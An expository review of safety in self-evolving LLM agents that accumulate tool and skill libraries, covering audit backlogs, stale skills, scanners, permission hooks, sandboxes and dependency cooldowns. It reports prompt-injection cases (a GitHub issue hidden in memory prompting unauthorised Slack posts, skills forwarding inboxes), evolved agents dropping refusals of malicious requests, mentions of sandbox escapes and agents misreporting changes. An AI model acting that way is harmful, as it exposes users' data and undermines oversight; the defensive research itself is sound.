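*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) argues that accumulated libraries behave like a ratchet, which turns in only one direction. Over time, a library gains dangerous abilities and loses its safeguards, even if nobody attacks it. An agent keeps the tools that help it finish tasks, and a dangerous tool can be very helpful. A tool that validates input or asks for permission slows work and sometimes blocks it, so the agent will come to prefer a faster tool without those checks.

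For example, suppose an assistant has 100 archive extraction tools, of which 60 check each path and 40 don't. Suppose also that the check rejects an unusual but harmless archive in 2% of tasks, and that the assistant discards any tool that fails once. After each tool has handled 50 harmless archives, all 40 tools without the check remain, but only about 22 of the 60 with it do (60 × 0.98⁵⁰). The share of unsafe tools has risen from 40% to 65%.

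The same process can also favor safe tools. If 3% of the archives are malicious and the assistant notices the harm each time, it also discards most of the unsafe tools. About nine of them remain after 50 tasks, and their share falls to about 28%. The outcome depends on whether including a check causes more failures that the assistant notices than omitting it does. A blocked task is obvious, but a malicious archive can put a file in the wrong place without causing an error.

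Lin and colleagues present the ratchet as an established property of such systems, but they argue for it without measuring it. They cite the misevolution study as support, but in its tool experiment each agent had only one chance to reuse the tool it had made, so tools never competed over time. They also repeat the figures of 76% and 93% as if they were typical, and write that agents rejected only 7% of "externally flagged" tools, although nobody had flagged the tools in the experiment.

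A different part of the misevolution study better supports the ratchet argument. Shao and colleagues used AFlow, a program that redesigns an agent's workflow, to improve its score on programming problems over 20 rounds. The best workflow wrote three solutions and chose among them. It looked harmless, but the agent's refusal rate for malicious requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. In one case, the agent wrote three versions of a program for sending spam and picked the most complete, which was also the most harmful. Selection for usefulness had made the agent less safe, as the argument predicts, though AFlow selected a workflow rather than a tool.

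The claim that the process is irreversible is weaker, because some systems remove what they have made. LILO rebuilt its library from basic commands in every round and kept a function only if it proved useful again. Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent described in the survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026), makes its own tools for editing and searching code while it works on a software problem. It reuses them mainly within that problem, so a flawed tool is less likely to affect other problems.

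Removing tools has limits too. LILO built functions from patterns that recurred in its solved tasks, so if an unsafe pattern was common in those solutions, rebuilding the library would bring it back. An agent that makes new tools for every problem may keep repeating its model's mistakes. It also loses part of the benefit of a library, since it can't reuse the tools that worked on the last problem.

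Tampered experience can also shape what an agent saves. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mixture of malicious and ordinary tasks. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method saved unsafe skills, and 15 later caused harm in a new session with only harmless requests. On one agent, checking skills, removing unsafe steps and retiring skills that had caused harm reduced harm from 21.3% to 4.0% of tasks.

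Retiring a function stops the assistant from calling it, but the ETH Zurich results suggest the flaw could survive. If the assistant has already used the function as an example, it may have repeated the mistake in code for other projects, and deleting the original won't fix those copies.

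## Why is automatically accumulated code hard to audit?

Suppose an assistant saves 20 functions every working day and people review five of them. After a working year of roughly 250 days, the library contains 5,000 functions, and 3,750 of them are unreviewed. Even if people reviewed ten a day, 2,500 would still be unreviewed.

An unreviewed function in an accumulated library can run again whenever its description fits a task. An assistant that generates new code for every task produces at least as much unreviewed code, but it usually runs each script once and discards it.

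### Deleting, merging and limiting

The simplest way to shrink the backlog is to delete functions. If the assistant deletes 12 of each day's 20 functions before anyone reviews them, eight a day remain, and the backlog after 250 days is (8 − 5) × 250 = 750.

Some systems delete far more than that. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (Tam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that attempt the same problem 50 or 100 times and save written lessons as they go. One version deleted any lesson that the agent hadn't selected for five attempts in a row. With one model, gpt-oss-120b, this left 31 lessons at the end of a run, compared with 312 without deletion. *SkillFlow* (2026) describes a system that created about 63 skills and kept 11. If only a tenth of the functions in the example survived, two a day would remain and the reviewers could keep up.

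Deletion has two drawbacks. The assistant may have run a function before deleting it, so a lot of unreviewed code may have run even if the backlog is short. And a function that looks useless now may be needed later. *Beyond Gain* (2026) says that maintainers of public skill collections face this second problem because they never see most of their users' tasks. The largest of these collections has about 100,000 entries.

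Merging similar functions keeps the library smaller but doesn't reduce the daily review work. If the assistant merges five of each day's 20 functions into existing ones, the library grows to 3,750 functions instead of 5,000. But each merge changes a function that someone may already have approved, so reviewers still have 20 new or changed functions to check every day. Tam and colleagues also found that merging could make it less clear when a lesson applied. For security, a condition such as "only for files this program saved" may be the most important part of a description.

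Limiting the library to 500 functions keeps the backlog of unreviewed functions below 500. But if the assistant deletes functions at random to make room for new ones, about three quarters of the library will still be unreviewed. If it deletes unreviewed functions first, reviewed ones will fill the library after 100 days, and from then on keeping a new function will mean deleting a reviewed one. A library can also exceed its limit, as one did in *Trackable Skill Library Lifecycle Management for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) because the system protected new skills until it had enough evidence to judge them.

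### Why each review is slow

The backlog also depends on how long each review takes, and several features of accumulated code make it slow to review.

A reviewer can ask a colleague what a function was for, but the model that wrote a stored function doesn't remember the session. Unless the assistant kept a record, the reviewer has to work out the purpose from the code and its description. The same kind of model usually writes the description too, and it may have misunderstood the code.

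Repeated editing makes it harder to tell what accumulated code is for. *SKILL-KD* (2026) describes a spreadsheet skill that grew to 50 rules and 2,930 words when a model edited it without seeing the earlier edits. Some rules referred to particular cells, such as P6:Q6. Each rule recorded a real failure, but a reader who didn't know the original spreadsheet couldn't tell whether it still mattered. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) reports tests in which models rewrote skills for up to 30 rounds without feedback and lost some kinds of content more than others. People also discard information. Gao, Baltes and colleagues examined a sample of 188 skills that developers had adapted from a registry and found 33 in which the developers had changed details of origin or distribution, for example by removing the author's name.

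Near-duplicates are another problem, because someone who repairs one copy has to find the rest. Suppose an assistant has saved ten slightly different functions for unpacking archives, all with the same flaw, and a search independently finds each one with a probability of 90%. The chance of finding all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Repairs to an original may also not reach its copies. Among 1,295 copied skills that developers had never edited, Gao, Baltes and colleagues found that 40.2% had missed at least one later update to the original. Where both the copy and the original had changed, 62.3% of the copies had diverged instead of incorporating the update.

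Functions also call other functions. If people have reviewed a random quarter of the library, the chance that they have reviewed a function and the three others it calls is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%. Reviewers can start with the functions that many others call, but a later change to one of those can invalidate their reviews of everything that calls it.

Song, Pu and Zhao (2026), in *SkillOps*, address this with a risk score that passes from each function to those that depend on it. If function s has a local risk of L(s), its full risk is

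R(s) = (1 − α) × L(s) + α × (the highest R among the functions it depends on)

where α is a number between 0 and 1. With α = 0.5, a function with a local risk of 0.1 that calls a helper with a risk of 0.8 gets a score of 0.45. This could tell a reviewer where to look first. In the experiment, however, turning it off lowered task success by only half a percentage point, and Song and colleagues didn't test whether it finds security flaws.

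A record of successful runs is little help either, as the unsafe archive tool showed.

### Functions that go out of date silently

A function that was safe when someone reviewed it can later become unsafe. Suppose a stored function uploads a file through a package that makes links private by default, and a new release makes them public by default. The function still runs and returns a link. Its code has not changed, so a reviewer who checks only new and edited functions has no reason to look at it again.

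In *Repo2Skill-Evo*, Duan, Shi and colleagues (2026) call this *silent staleness* and test whether agents can correct it. They took 105 new releases of 57 open-source projects, mostly AI software. For each release, two models wrote skills explaining how to use the old version, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. The researchers then identified every line that the new release had clearly made wrong, finding 12,217 in total and a median of 92 per release.

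Six agents received the old skills and the full list of code changes, and had to update the skills. The main score, F₁, combines precision and recall. If G is the set of stale lines and R the set of old lines that the agent changed or removed, then

F₁ = 2|G ∩ R| / (|G| + |R|)

For example, suppose 92 lines are stale and an agent changes 100 lines, of which 69 are stale. Its precision is 69%, its recall 75% and its F₁ score about 72%. That score is slightly better than the best agent's average, but the agent still leaves 23 stale lines unchanged.

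| Model | F₁ score | Runs in which it found every affected file | Changed lines that weren't on the stale list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.7% | 75.9% | 24.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 64.3% | 78.1% | 27.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8% | 69.2% | 44.3% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 47.0% | 25.7% | 28.6% |
| Doubao Seed2 Pro | 39.8% | 10.5% | 25.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 29.9% | 9.5% | 22.7% |

The agents failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 corrected the most stale lines, 74.6%, but it changed almost three times as many lines as necessary. MiniMax-M2.5 corrected only 22.6%. On the 20 hardest releases, telling the agents which files were affected raised the average score from 32.8% to 45.0%, so they often made mistakes even with that information.

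The test doesn't show how common staleness is, because the researchers chose releases that had made skills stale. Newer models may do better. The precision score counts any edit outside the list as a mistake, even a harmless improvement.

An assistant also needs to know when a skill needs attention. An alarm for every new version number would be useless, since most changes don't matter. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, separate the changes that matter by asking what role a value plays in the skill. A version number in a comment is incidental, but the same number in an installation command is an assumption that has to hold. Their program, SkillGuard, has a model extract each assumption as a contract

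c = (t, r, v, e)

where t is the type of assumption, r its role (operational or incidental), v the value and e the passage that contains it. SkillGuard raises an alarm only when a change breaks an operational contract.

The evaluation of SkillGuard used 880 pairs of skills and changes. The change broke the skill in 281 pairs and was harmless in the other 599. Simple checks without contracts raised false alarms in 40% of the harmless cases, while SkillGuard raised none. With the best model, SkillGuard caught 76% of the harmful changes. It also helped with repairs. A model fixed 10% of stale skills in one attempt when told only that they were stale, but 78% when told which assumption had failed.

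The 76% comes from a test in which SkillGuard received a description of each change. In practice it has to find changes itself, which it can't do when an assumption has no public source to check. In a trial on 49 real skills, at least 86% of its alarms were correct by a conservative count, but that figure doesn't measure how many problems it missed. For many changes, the check on repairs only confirmed that the new value was present and the old one was gone, without running the skill.

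Both studies tested skills, but stored functions depend on outside software in the same way. A function that calls a missing command will fail with an error, so the more dangerous changes to that software are those that let the function keep running. Generated code has an advantage if the model reads the current documentation before writing, but a model that relies on its training may write code for an outdated version.

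### Does maintenance make a library safer?

Zhang, Cui and colleagues argue in *Library Drift* (2026) that a library that only grows can leave an agent worse off than having no library. Old and duplicate skills crowd useful ones out of the search results, and a misleading skill causes failures that look like ordinary bad luck. Drift means that the agent's expected success rate with the library at a given round is lower than its expected success rate without skills.

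To prevent this, they gave each skill a score:

(successes − failures) / trials

Claude Opus 4.7 wrote, selected and judged the skills over 100 rounds of difficult Python problems. The system kept at most 50 skills active and retired a skill once it had at least 100 trials and a score of −0.10 or lower. Claude's success rate on problems held back for testing rose from 25.8% to an average of 58.4% in the last rounds, by which time the system had retired 89 skills.

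This is good evidence that a small, managed library can help, but not that unlimited growth does harm, because Zhang and colleagues never tested a library without a limit. Doubling the limit to 100 skills produced about the same average gain, with more variation between runs. The only version that ended up worse than it started retired skills too quickly. It evaluated them after 20 trials, too few to separate bad skills from unlucky ones, and had two left at the end.

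Other results also favour selecting skills over adding more. In *Selm* (2026), adding five skills to a library of five left accuracy on spreadsheet tasks at 17.5%. Accuracy rose to 30.0% in the next round, when the system added two more skills and marked down four. The improvement may not have come from marking skills down, since that round also added skills.

SkillOps maintains a library by merging duplicates, repairing or retiring skills that fail, and adding checks on their results. Song and colleagues tested it on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks such as putting a clean cup in a cupboard. With a library of 200 skills, the full system completed 79.5% of tasks, and 71.9% without library maintenance. Other agents gained only 0 to 2.9 percentage points from using a library that SkillOps had maintained, so most of SkillOps' lead over those agents came from how it planned tasks.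 A separate test used larger, partly artificial libraries, to which Song and colleagues had added deliberately damaged skills.

All these experiments measured whether agents completed their tasks, which is only indirect evidence about security. A maintained library is smaller, so it is easier to audit, and checks on results may catch some dangerous mistakes. But the archive tool with the missing check would get a perfect score of 1 under Zhang and colleagues' formula as long as it processed only harmless archives, so the system would never retire it.

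Maintenance can also be necessary for security even when it does nothing for performance. When Zhang and colleagues turned off either of their two safeguards against duplicate skills, the success rate rose slightly, but by no more than chance could explain. A developer who cares only about the success rate therefore has little reason to remove duplicates, even though each one is another place where a flaw can survive.

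### Does the library earn its audit?

Auditing a stored function saves work only if the assistant uses the function again, and two early systems hardly ever did. *Library Learning Doesn't* (Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si, 2024) examined LEGO-Prover, which stored proven mathematical statements called lemmas, and TroVE, which stored Python functions for solving mathematical problems. Both had been reported to perform better than systems without a library.

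LEGO-Prover had learned more than 20,000 lemmas, but only 1,233 (about 6%) appeared in the prompts that led to its final proofs. It reused only one lemma word for word, and only once. TroVE ended with 15 functions and reused two of them, `is_perfect_square` and `is_prime`, a total of three times in correct answers to 3,201 questions.

Berlot-Attwell and colleagues then tested the systems without reuse. On a sample of 12 problems, LEGO-Prover solved only one fewer without a shared library. TroVE did better without reuse in three of the four areas tested. The libraries apparently didn't cause the improvements. The researchers suspected that the systems did well because they corrected their own mistakes and compared several attempts.

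These systems used models that are now very old, but the result didn't depend on the oldest ones. In *LLM Library Learning Fails*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025) ran LEGO-Prover with GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and o3-mini. The models sometimes copied a stored lemma into a proof, but no lemma appeared word for word in two proofs. LEGO-Prover also used about 6 to 14 times as much computing per attempt as a simpler method that prompted the model directly for a proof. With o3-mini and the same number of attempts, LEGO-Prover solved 27.8% of a small set of problems and the simpler method solved 19.4%. With the same amount of computing, LEGO-Prover solved 15.3%, so its advantage disappeared.

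Newer evidence is more favourable, but much of it concerns written lessons instead of stored code. In Tam and colleagues' experiments from November 2026, an unmanaged lesson library improved results by 2.1% on average compared with having none. Deleting unused lessons added another 4.1%. The more capable models used their libraries less. The model gpt-oss-120b picked between six and seven lessons per attempt, while gpt-6-sol picked about one for every two attempts. Each library served only one problem, so the study doesn't show whether lessons help with later problems.

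The source of a skill seems to matter as well. Jiang and colleagues report that only one of five configurations improved on the benchmark SkillsBench when agents wrote their own skills. Expert-corrected skills did much better in a small test by Duan and colleagues on ten software projects. GPT-5.4 scored 8.7 out of 10 with the skills, using about 52,000 tokens, and 8.6 when it read the project's source code instead, using about 273,000. Without either, it scored 5.9. Reuse can therefore save a great deal of work, at least after a person has checked the skills.

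Usage is a good guide to which functions need an audit, though not to their value, since agents can use skills often without benefiting much, as Li notes in a survey of the field. Suppose the assistant in the opening example reuses only 6% of its 5,000 functions, the same as the share of LEGO-Prover's lemmas that reached its final prompts. If people review each function just before its first reuse, they have 300 to check in 250 days, well within their limit of five a day. The assistant has to wait for each review, and the first run of every function still goes unreviewed, as it would with generated code. If the assistant reuses most of its functions, the backlog returns, though auditing them is also more useful.

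### Can models do the auditing?

Models could take over some of the reviewing. In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) used agents to look for vulnerabilities in operating systems, device software and web applications. They found about 200 distinct crashes in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers. One came from a flaw that had survived more than four years of automated testing and human review, although the fix changed just one line.

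People then have to confirm the findings. Agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities in about 25 web applications, with a demonstration of each. The researchers had other agents select those that a remote attacker could use, which left about half for people to check by hand. Many were false alarms, even though the agents had run the demonstrations. Some demonstrations worked only in the test environment. In one case, an agent reported that one user could see another's data, but the application was meant to show both users the same data.

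That mistake would be easy to make in an accumulated library. The agent could read the code but didn't know what its owners had intended, and a library that an assistant built for itself may have no record of what its code was meant to do.

Someone also has to fix confirmed flaws. When Bajaj and colleagues wrote their paper, more than 20 of the kernel bugs had received numbers in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and the team was still reporting the rest to the developers. The kernel has thousands of developers to deal with such reports, but an assistant's private library may have only one user to deal with its flaws.

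To estimate the effect on the backlog, suppose 10% of the 5,000 functions are flawed, and a model catches 70% of the flaws but also wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions. These numbers are invented, though the 70% is close to the 69.9% of cases in which agents recognised flaws in their own code.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Sound | 225 | 4,275 | 4,500 |
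| Total | 575 | 4,425 | 5,000 |

People now have 575 functions to check, which takes 115 working days at five a day, compared with 1,000 days for the whole library. But 150 flawed functions remain, and users may trust them more because they have passed an audit.

A second model could look for the remaining flaws. If it also catches 70% and its mistakes are independent of the first model's, only 45 flawed functions are left. If it misses exactly the same flaws as the first model, all 150 are left. The author and the auditor can also share errors, since a model that left out a check when it wrote a function may fail to detect the omission when it reviews the function.

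*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026), which studies models that judge answers without knowing the correct one, finds that a model's ability to solve a problem limits its ability to judge answers to it. This suggests that a model will be poor at auditing code that it couldn't have written correctly, but there is little direct evidence on how often this happens in code audits. A model may still catch the many flaws that come from carelessness rather than ignorance when someone asks it to look.

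Bajaj and colleagues offer a more encouraging example. Their agents rewrote 24 widely used C libraries in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Although instructed to avoid other known flaws in the originals, the agents reintroduced some. A single search by an agent then found several such flaws per library on average. The paper lists only GPT models for this work, so the agent that searched for flaws probably came from the same model family as the agents that wrote the code, yet it still found their mistakes.

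However, the auditor had a list of the earlier flaws to look for. The originals had been in use for years, and other people had found and recorded their flaws. A function that an assistant wrote last week has no such history, so its auditor must think of possible flaws unaided. Using another company's model may help, but different models can make the same mistakes, as the three email senders showed.

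## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Audits by people or models will not find every flaw in a library, so a team also needs defences that still work when an audit misses one. A defence can act before a component enters the library, when the assistant chooses it, while it runs, or when it changes.

### Scanning before installation

Most skill scanners look for malicious skills and examine them one at a time, so they can miss honest mistakes and pairs of skills that are dangerous only together. In October, *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) presented a scanner that looks for both.

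The scanner checks each skill by searching for 41 suspicious text patterns and tracing data through the code, for example to see whether text from a web page could end up running as a command. A model separately reads the instructions for places where an outsider could control the agent. One skill, from the project Streamlit, had agents treat the details of a GitHub issue as the specification for a feature and build it without asking for approval. Its author meant well, but anyone who could influence the issue could direct the agent.

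To check combinations of skills, the scanner builds a graph with a link wherever one skill's output can reach another, such as through a shared file. A model adds links for output that passes through the conversation. The scanner then looks for dangerous paths, for example from a skill that reads private data to one that sends data out. In both kinds of check, another model call must support each finding with quotations from the skills' files. The scanner discards quotations it can't find in the files and rejects findings that have no evidence left.

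| Test | Dangerous cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5,520 single skills (SkillTrustBench) | 95.1% | 7.1% |
| 1,000 single skills (MalSkillBench) | 91.0% | 1.2% |
| 1,325 sets of skills (SCR-Bench) | 99.6% | 1.4% |

If 0.16% of the skills in a registry are malicious, a false-alarm rate of 1.2% still means about eight false alarms for each malicious skill caught. The scanner did better on real skills, partly because it was looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than malicious code. In 1,587 skills from popular GitHub projects, it reported 59 flaws, and three outside analysts confirmed 53 of them. None of the skills was malicious, and the analysts rated 41 of the 53 flaws as low severity. They also read 52 skills in full and found nine flaws, eight of which the scanner had caught. Those skills came from projects where the scanner had already found flaws, so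 it may miss more in other projects.

The result for combinations is harder to interpret. A model that read the same sets of skills without the graph caught nearly as many dangerous ones but raised 362 false alarms, compared with the scanner's nine. However, the scanner's rules closely match the kinds of risk in SCR-Bench. Among the 1.26 million possible pairs of GitHub skills, the scanner found only two dangerous combinations. At the 4% rate roughly estimated for ClawHub, there would be about 50,000. Much of the gap probably arises because that estimate counted capabilities, while the scanner required evidence of a path between the skills. The scanner may also have missed many dangerous combinations, and nobody has measured how many real ones it catches.

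One of the two combinations joined a skill that searches old conversations to one that posts on Slack. The researchers hid an instruction in a GitHub issue that an agent had read in an earlier session. When an agent later retrieved that session, it tried to send an unauthorised message in 2 of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and 7 of 12 with GLM-5. The suggested fix was a different Slack skill that requires approval for its messages without making the user approve every other command. Across all 55 confirmed findings, the suggested fixes blocked the attack in every trial and left the legitimate task working in 47 cases.

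Scanning skills takes little time. A model read the instructions of 1,553 skills in 55 minutes, and confirming the findings took up to another hour. But the scanner doesn't run skills or examine what they download later. In the set of 52, it missed one flaw, in which text that a skill downloaded during installation became a standing instruction.

Gandhi and colleagues also didn't test the scanner against skills designed to fool it, and attackers adapt. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) found that some detectors for npm packages became less accurate as malware came to look more like ordinary code.

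### Checking what the assistant chooses

A safe package can still have unsafe versions, and models often recall old version numbers from their training. OpenSSF (2025), a foundation for open-source security, recommends instructing assistants to prefer the latest stable release. But an assistant can ignore that instruction. In the misevolution tests, safety reminders led to more refusals but didn't make every agent careful.

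*YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) instead uses a *hook*, a program that the assistant's software runs at fixed points, whatever the model decides. When an agent tries to add a package to a project, YUL looks the package up in its registry. If the package doesn't exist, or the requested version rules out the latest release, YUL blocks the change and returns a correction, and the agent tries again.

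Two agents each attempted 60 programming tasks three times. Without YUL, Claude Code with Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 42 of 146 valid runs (29%), and OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash did so in 54 of 139 (39%). The agents chose no outdated versions with npm or PyPI, but did so in every run with GitHub Actions, which automates tests and releases, because it has no install command that looks up the latest version.

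With YUL on, Opus again started with an outdated version in 42 runs and DeepSeek in 54. YUL moved them to the latest release in 39 and 52 of these, respectively. In two of Opus's three failures, YUL couldn't read the way packages were listed. In the third, Opus kept an old version for compatibility. In both of DeepSeek's failures, it treated YUL's correction as a possible prompt injection because the new version numbers were unfamiliar to it. OpenCode had returned the correction as an ordinary error message, without identifying its source.

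YUL stops an agent from installing a package that doesn't exist, but it doesn't block a package that an attacker has already registered under an invented name. It also doesn't check whether the latest release is safe.

### Permissions for skills

A skill may pass a scan and later do something harmful. *SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is designed to block the harmful action itself by giving each skill a list of permissions and checking every action against it. A separate system by Fan and colleagues, also named SkillGuard, checks whether stored skills have gone out of date but doesn't restrict what they do.

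The list is a file called a manifest. Each entry lists a capability, such as READ_FILE or POST_WEB, and whether to allow it, deny it or ask the user. An entry can also limit a capability, for example to the project folder. Android apps declare their permissions in a similar way.

SkillGuard runs as a hook before every tool call. It translates the call into a capability and looks for a matching entry. Shell commands are harder to translate, because one command can start a script that does almost anything. For these, a separate model reads the command and the script and lists the capabilities they need. If this analysis fails, SkillGuard blocks the command. When SkillGuard asks the user about an action, they can allow it once, allow it for the session or refuse. The entry's limits still apply when the user allows the action for the session.

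In one test, the researchers altered a skill for editing Word documents so that it also ran a "backup" script that would send the document to an attacker. The manifest allowed the skill to read files but not to post data to the web. SkillGuard detected that the script needed the POST_WEB permission and blocked it.

Pan and colleagues read 1,260 public skills to see whether their categories were broad enough. The categories covered all but one of the 1,408 uses of files, websites and other resources they found. They then tested three agents on 50 attacks that blended into a skill's instructions and 50 that were obvious.

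| Agent | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 78% → 54% | 56% → 36% | 93% → 93% |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5.4 mini) | 24% → 6% | 48% → 14% | 98% → 78% |
| Claude Code (Haiku 4.5) | 4% → 2% | 6% → 4% | 71% → 71% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

The first figure in each cell is without SkillGuard and the second is with it. SkillGuard stopped about half of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. It also reduced the share of legitimate tasks that Codex completed by 20 percentage points, probably because the manifests left out permissions the tasks needed. The paper calls this loss slight, but a developer would notice if one task in five stopped working. SkillGuard increased token use by an average of 24.7%. Codex took almost twice as long with it,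 while Claude Code finished sooner because it tended to stop once SkillGuard had blocked something.

Many of the remaining attacks used only permissions that the skill already had. An email skill must be able to send email, so SkillGuard didn't stop an instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. A list of approved recipients might have stopped it. But that kind of limit wouldn't have stopped another attack, which replaced politically sensitive words in a document the skill was supposed to edit.

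The test also used honest manifests, which two researchers wrote by hand from the safe versions of the skills before adding the attacks. This resembles a hijacked skill whose manifest hasn't changed, but a malicious author could declare POST_WEB from the start. SkillGuard therefore narrows the consent gap, but someone still has to judge whether the declared permissions are reasonable.

Pan and colleagues argue that SkillGuard would stop more attacks in practice, because the test approved every declared permission, whereas real users could refuse some. That is possible, but only if users read the prompts. In an accumulated library, a model would probably write the manifests too, and could leave things out as it does in descriptions.

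### Limiting the damage

Scanners and permission checks have to recognise a harmful action. Isolation and short-lived credentials limit the damage even if nobody notices the attack.

A program in a sandbox can reach only certain files and network addresses. Unlike SkillGuard, a sandbox doesn't depend on predicting what a script will do. If the FutureSearch engineer had run the MCP server in a sandbox that contained only the server's own files, the LiteLLM malware could have stolen any keys the server needed, but not the other passwords on the laptop. If the sandbox had also allowed connections only to a short list of addresses, the malware couldn't have sent anything to the attackers' server.

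The drawback of a sandbox is mostly inconvenience. Someone has to decide what each task needs, and every exception makes the sandbox weaker. A sandbox also can't prevent misuse of what is inside it, so an assistant that can read and send the user's email can still forward it to the wrong person. Some sandboxes save a snapshot of the files so that the user can undo destructive changes, but a snapshot can't undo a leak. Sandboxes can also have flaws, and Sharma and colleagues cite research on how often leading models escape from the containers that usually hold coding agents.

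A short-lived credential stops working after minutes or hours. If LiteLLM's exposed master key had expired after a day, the October attacker would have needed another way in. Expiry doesn't help against malware that uses a key immediately or can request a new one, so each key's permissions also matter. If LiteLLM's agents had used a token with fewer permissions, the attacker could have proposed a malicious change but not released it.

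### Should you pin or update?

Pinning a package keeps out malicious new releases, but also keeps any flaws in the old version. YUL instead requires the latest release, which brings in fixes but could have made the March attack on LiteLLM worse. An agent that added LiteLLM to a project while a malicious version was the newest would have had to accept it. YUL would also have blocked an agent from writing the version limit that kept the FutureSearch engineer's own project safe.

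Outdated versions aren't always dangerous, so a narrower hook could block only versions with published vulnerabilities. Sharma and colleagues mention one by Bagmar and Saraf that rejects install commands for misspelled, nonexistent, untrusted or known-vulnerable packages. It caught 10 of 11 attack scenarios.

Pinning only the packages that a project names directly can also increase its exposure to malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated npm installations over 12 months and found this effect in projects with at least 498 packages, counting the dependencies of dependencies. About 26% of the GitHub projects in the study were that large. npm tries to install one copy of a package that suits everything that needs it. An exact pin can prevent this sharing, so npm installs more copies, and some of the packages deeper in the tree can still change.

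A *lock file* largely solves this for an application because it records the exact version of every package in its dependency tree, but a package can't pass its lock file on to the projects that use it. A study by He and colleagues estimates that pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen npm packages would reduce the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%, or by up to 75% if npm let packages pass on their pinned versions.

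A simple compromise is to wait a few days before adopting a new release.

| Rule | A malicious release that the registry removes within hours | A known flaw with a fix released today |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the latest version | Exposed | Fixed at the next update |
| Keep one version indefinitely | Safe | Exposed indefinitely |
| Wait three days | Safe | Exposed for three more days |
| Wait three days, except for security fixes | Safe, unless it passes for a security fix | Fixed at the next update |

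Waiting three days before installing a new release would usually be enough to avoid a malicious one. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (2026) reconstructed attacks on package registries and found that malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and for at most 2.5 days where the duration was known. Another review, described in *package managers need to cool down* (2026), found that eight of ten attacks lasted less than a week, so some would outlast a three-day wait. Waiting three days would have avoided both attacks on LiteLLM.

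GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, now waits three days by default, except for security updates, according to GitHub's *The case for a cooldown*. The default is important because few projects turned the feature on when it was off by default. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that only 135 of 1,462 popular projects had done so in about ten months.

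One objection, in *on dependency cooldowns* (2025), is that waiting delays bug fixes and security patches. The exemption for security fixes answers much of this, but only when someone has identified a fix as one. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* objects that people who wait depend on others to install the malware first. This is partly true, since the engineer who reported the March attack was a victim. But researchers and automated scanners also examine new releases, without waiting for anyone else to install them. If everyone waited, attacks that only show up in use would take longer to find, but those that scanners can detect would reach far fewer people.

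Waiting doesn't help against a backdoor that stays hidden for months. Dependabot's delay also applies only to updates that Dependabot proposes, so it wouldn't have stopped uvx from fetching the malicious LiteLLM. To prevent that, the engineer would have needed the separate waiting-period setting in uv, the package manager that includes uvx. A better version of YUL could tell agents to use the newest release that is at least three days old, and to accept a newer one only if it fixes a known vulnerability.

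### Records for a function that a model wrote

When someone discovers a flaw in a package, a team has to find out where it uses that package. An inventory of components, or *software bill of materials*, makes this easy. OpenSSF recommends creating one in a standard format such as SPDX or CycloneDX, along with signed records of how the software was built. Its guide also quotes advice from the French and German security agencies to mark AI-generated code and record which tools produced it.

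A model-written function in an accumulated library has no publisher or version number, so its record would need more detail. For the archive tool that lacked a path check, it might look like this:

| What to record | Example | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the code and description | One fingerprint for each | Shows whether either has changed since the review |
| The model, assistant and date | Names and exact versions | Helps find similar functions if the model often makes a certain mistake |
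| The original request | "Unpack this archive I made yesterday" | Shows what the function was for |
| Code the model read while writing | An older archive function | Helps trace a copied flaw |
| Everything the function calls | Python 3.13 and its `tarfile` module | Shows that it lacks the protection added in Python 3.14 |
| Permissions and conditions of use | Writes to one folder; only for the user's own archives | Gives the assistant and the permission system something to check |
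| Tests and reviews | Two harmless archives; no security review | Keeps a successful run from looking like an audit |

A record of origin for an ordinary package can name the source code and the build system, and someone else may be able to repeat the build and compare the results. Repeating a request to a model may produce different code, so the record has to identify the exact code the model wrote. The assistant's software should automatically record the model version, the files read and the test results, because agents sometimes describe changes they haven't made. The signing key should stay outside the sandbox, or malicious code inside the sandbox could sign itself. The original request may contain private information, so a team may need to store it separately.

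Even a signed record doesn't show that the code is safe, as LiteLLM's October release showed. The package manager pnpm has a rule that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than earlier ones. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, that rule flagged only 17 of 41 malicious releases. Accepting only known publishers would have stopped none of the 21 malicious npm releases whose publisher the study identified, because the attackers used accounts that had published the packages before.

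### What the EU requires

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers that sell hardware and software in the EU to assess the security risks of their products and exercise "due diligence when integrating components sourced from third parties", according to DataGuidance's summary, so they can't simply blame a package's author if they never checked the package. The Act also lets the European Commission specify the format and contents of software inventories, according to the legal text on EUR-Lex.

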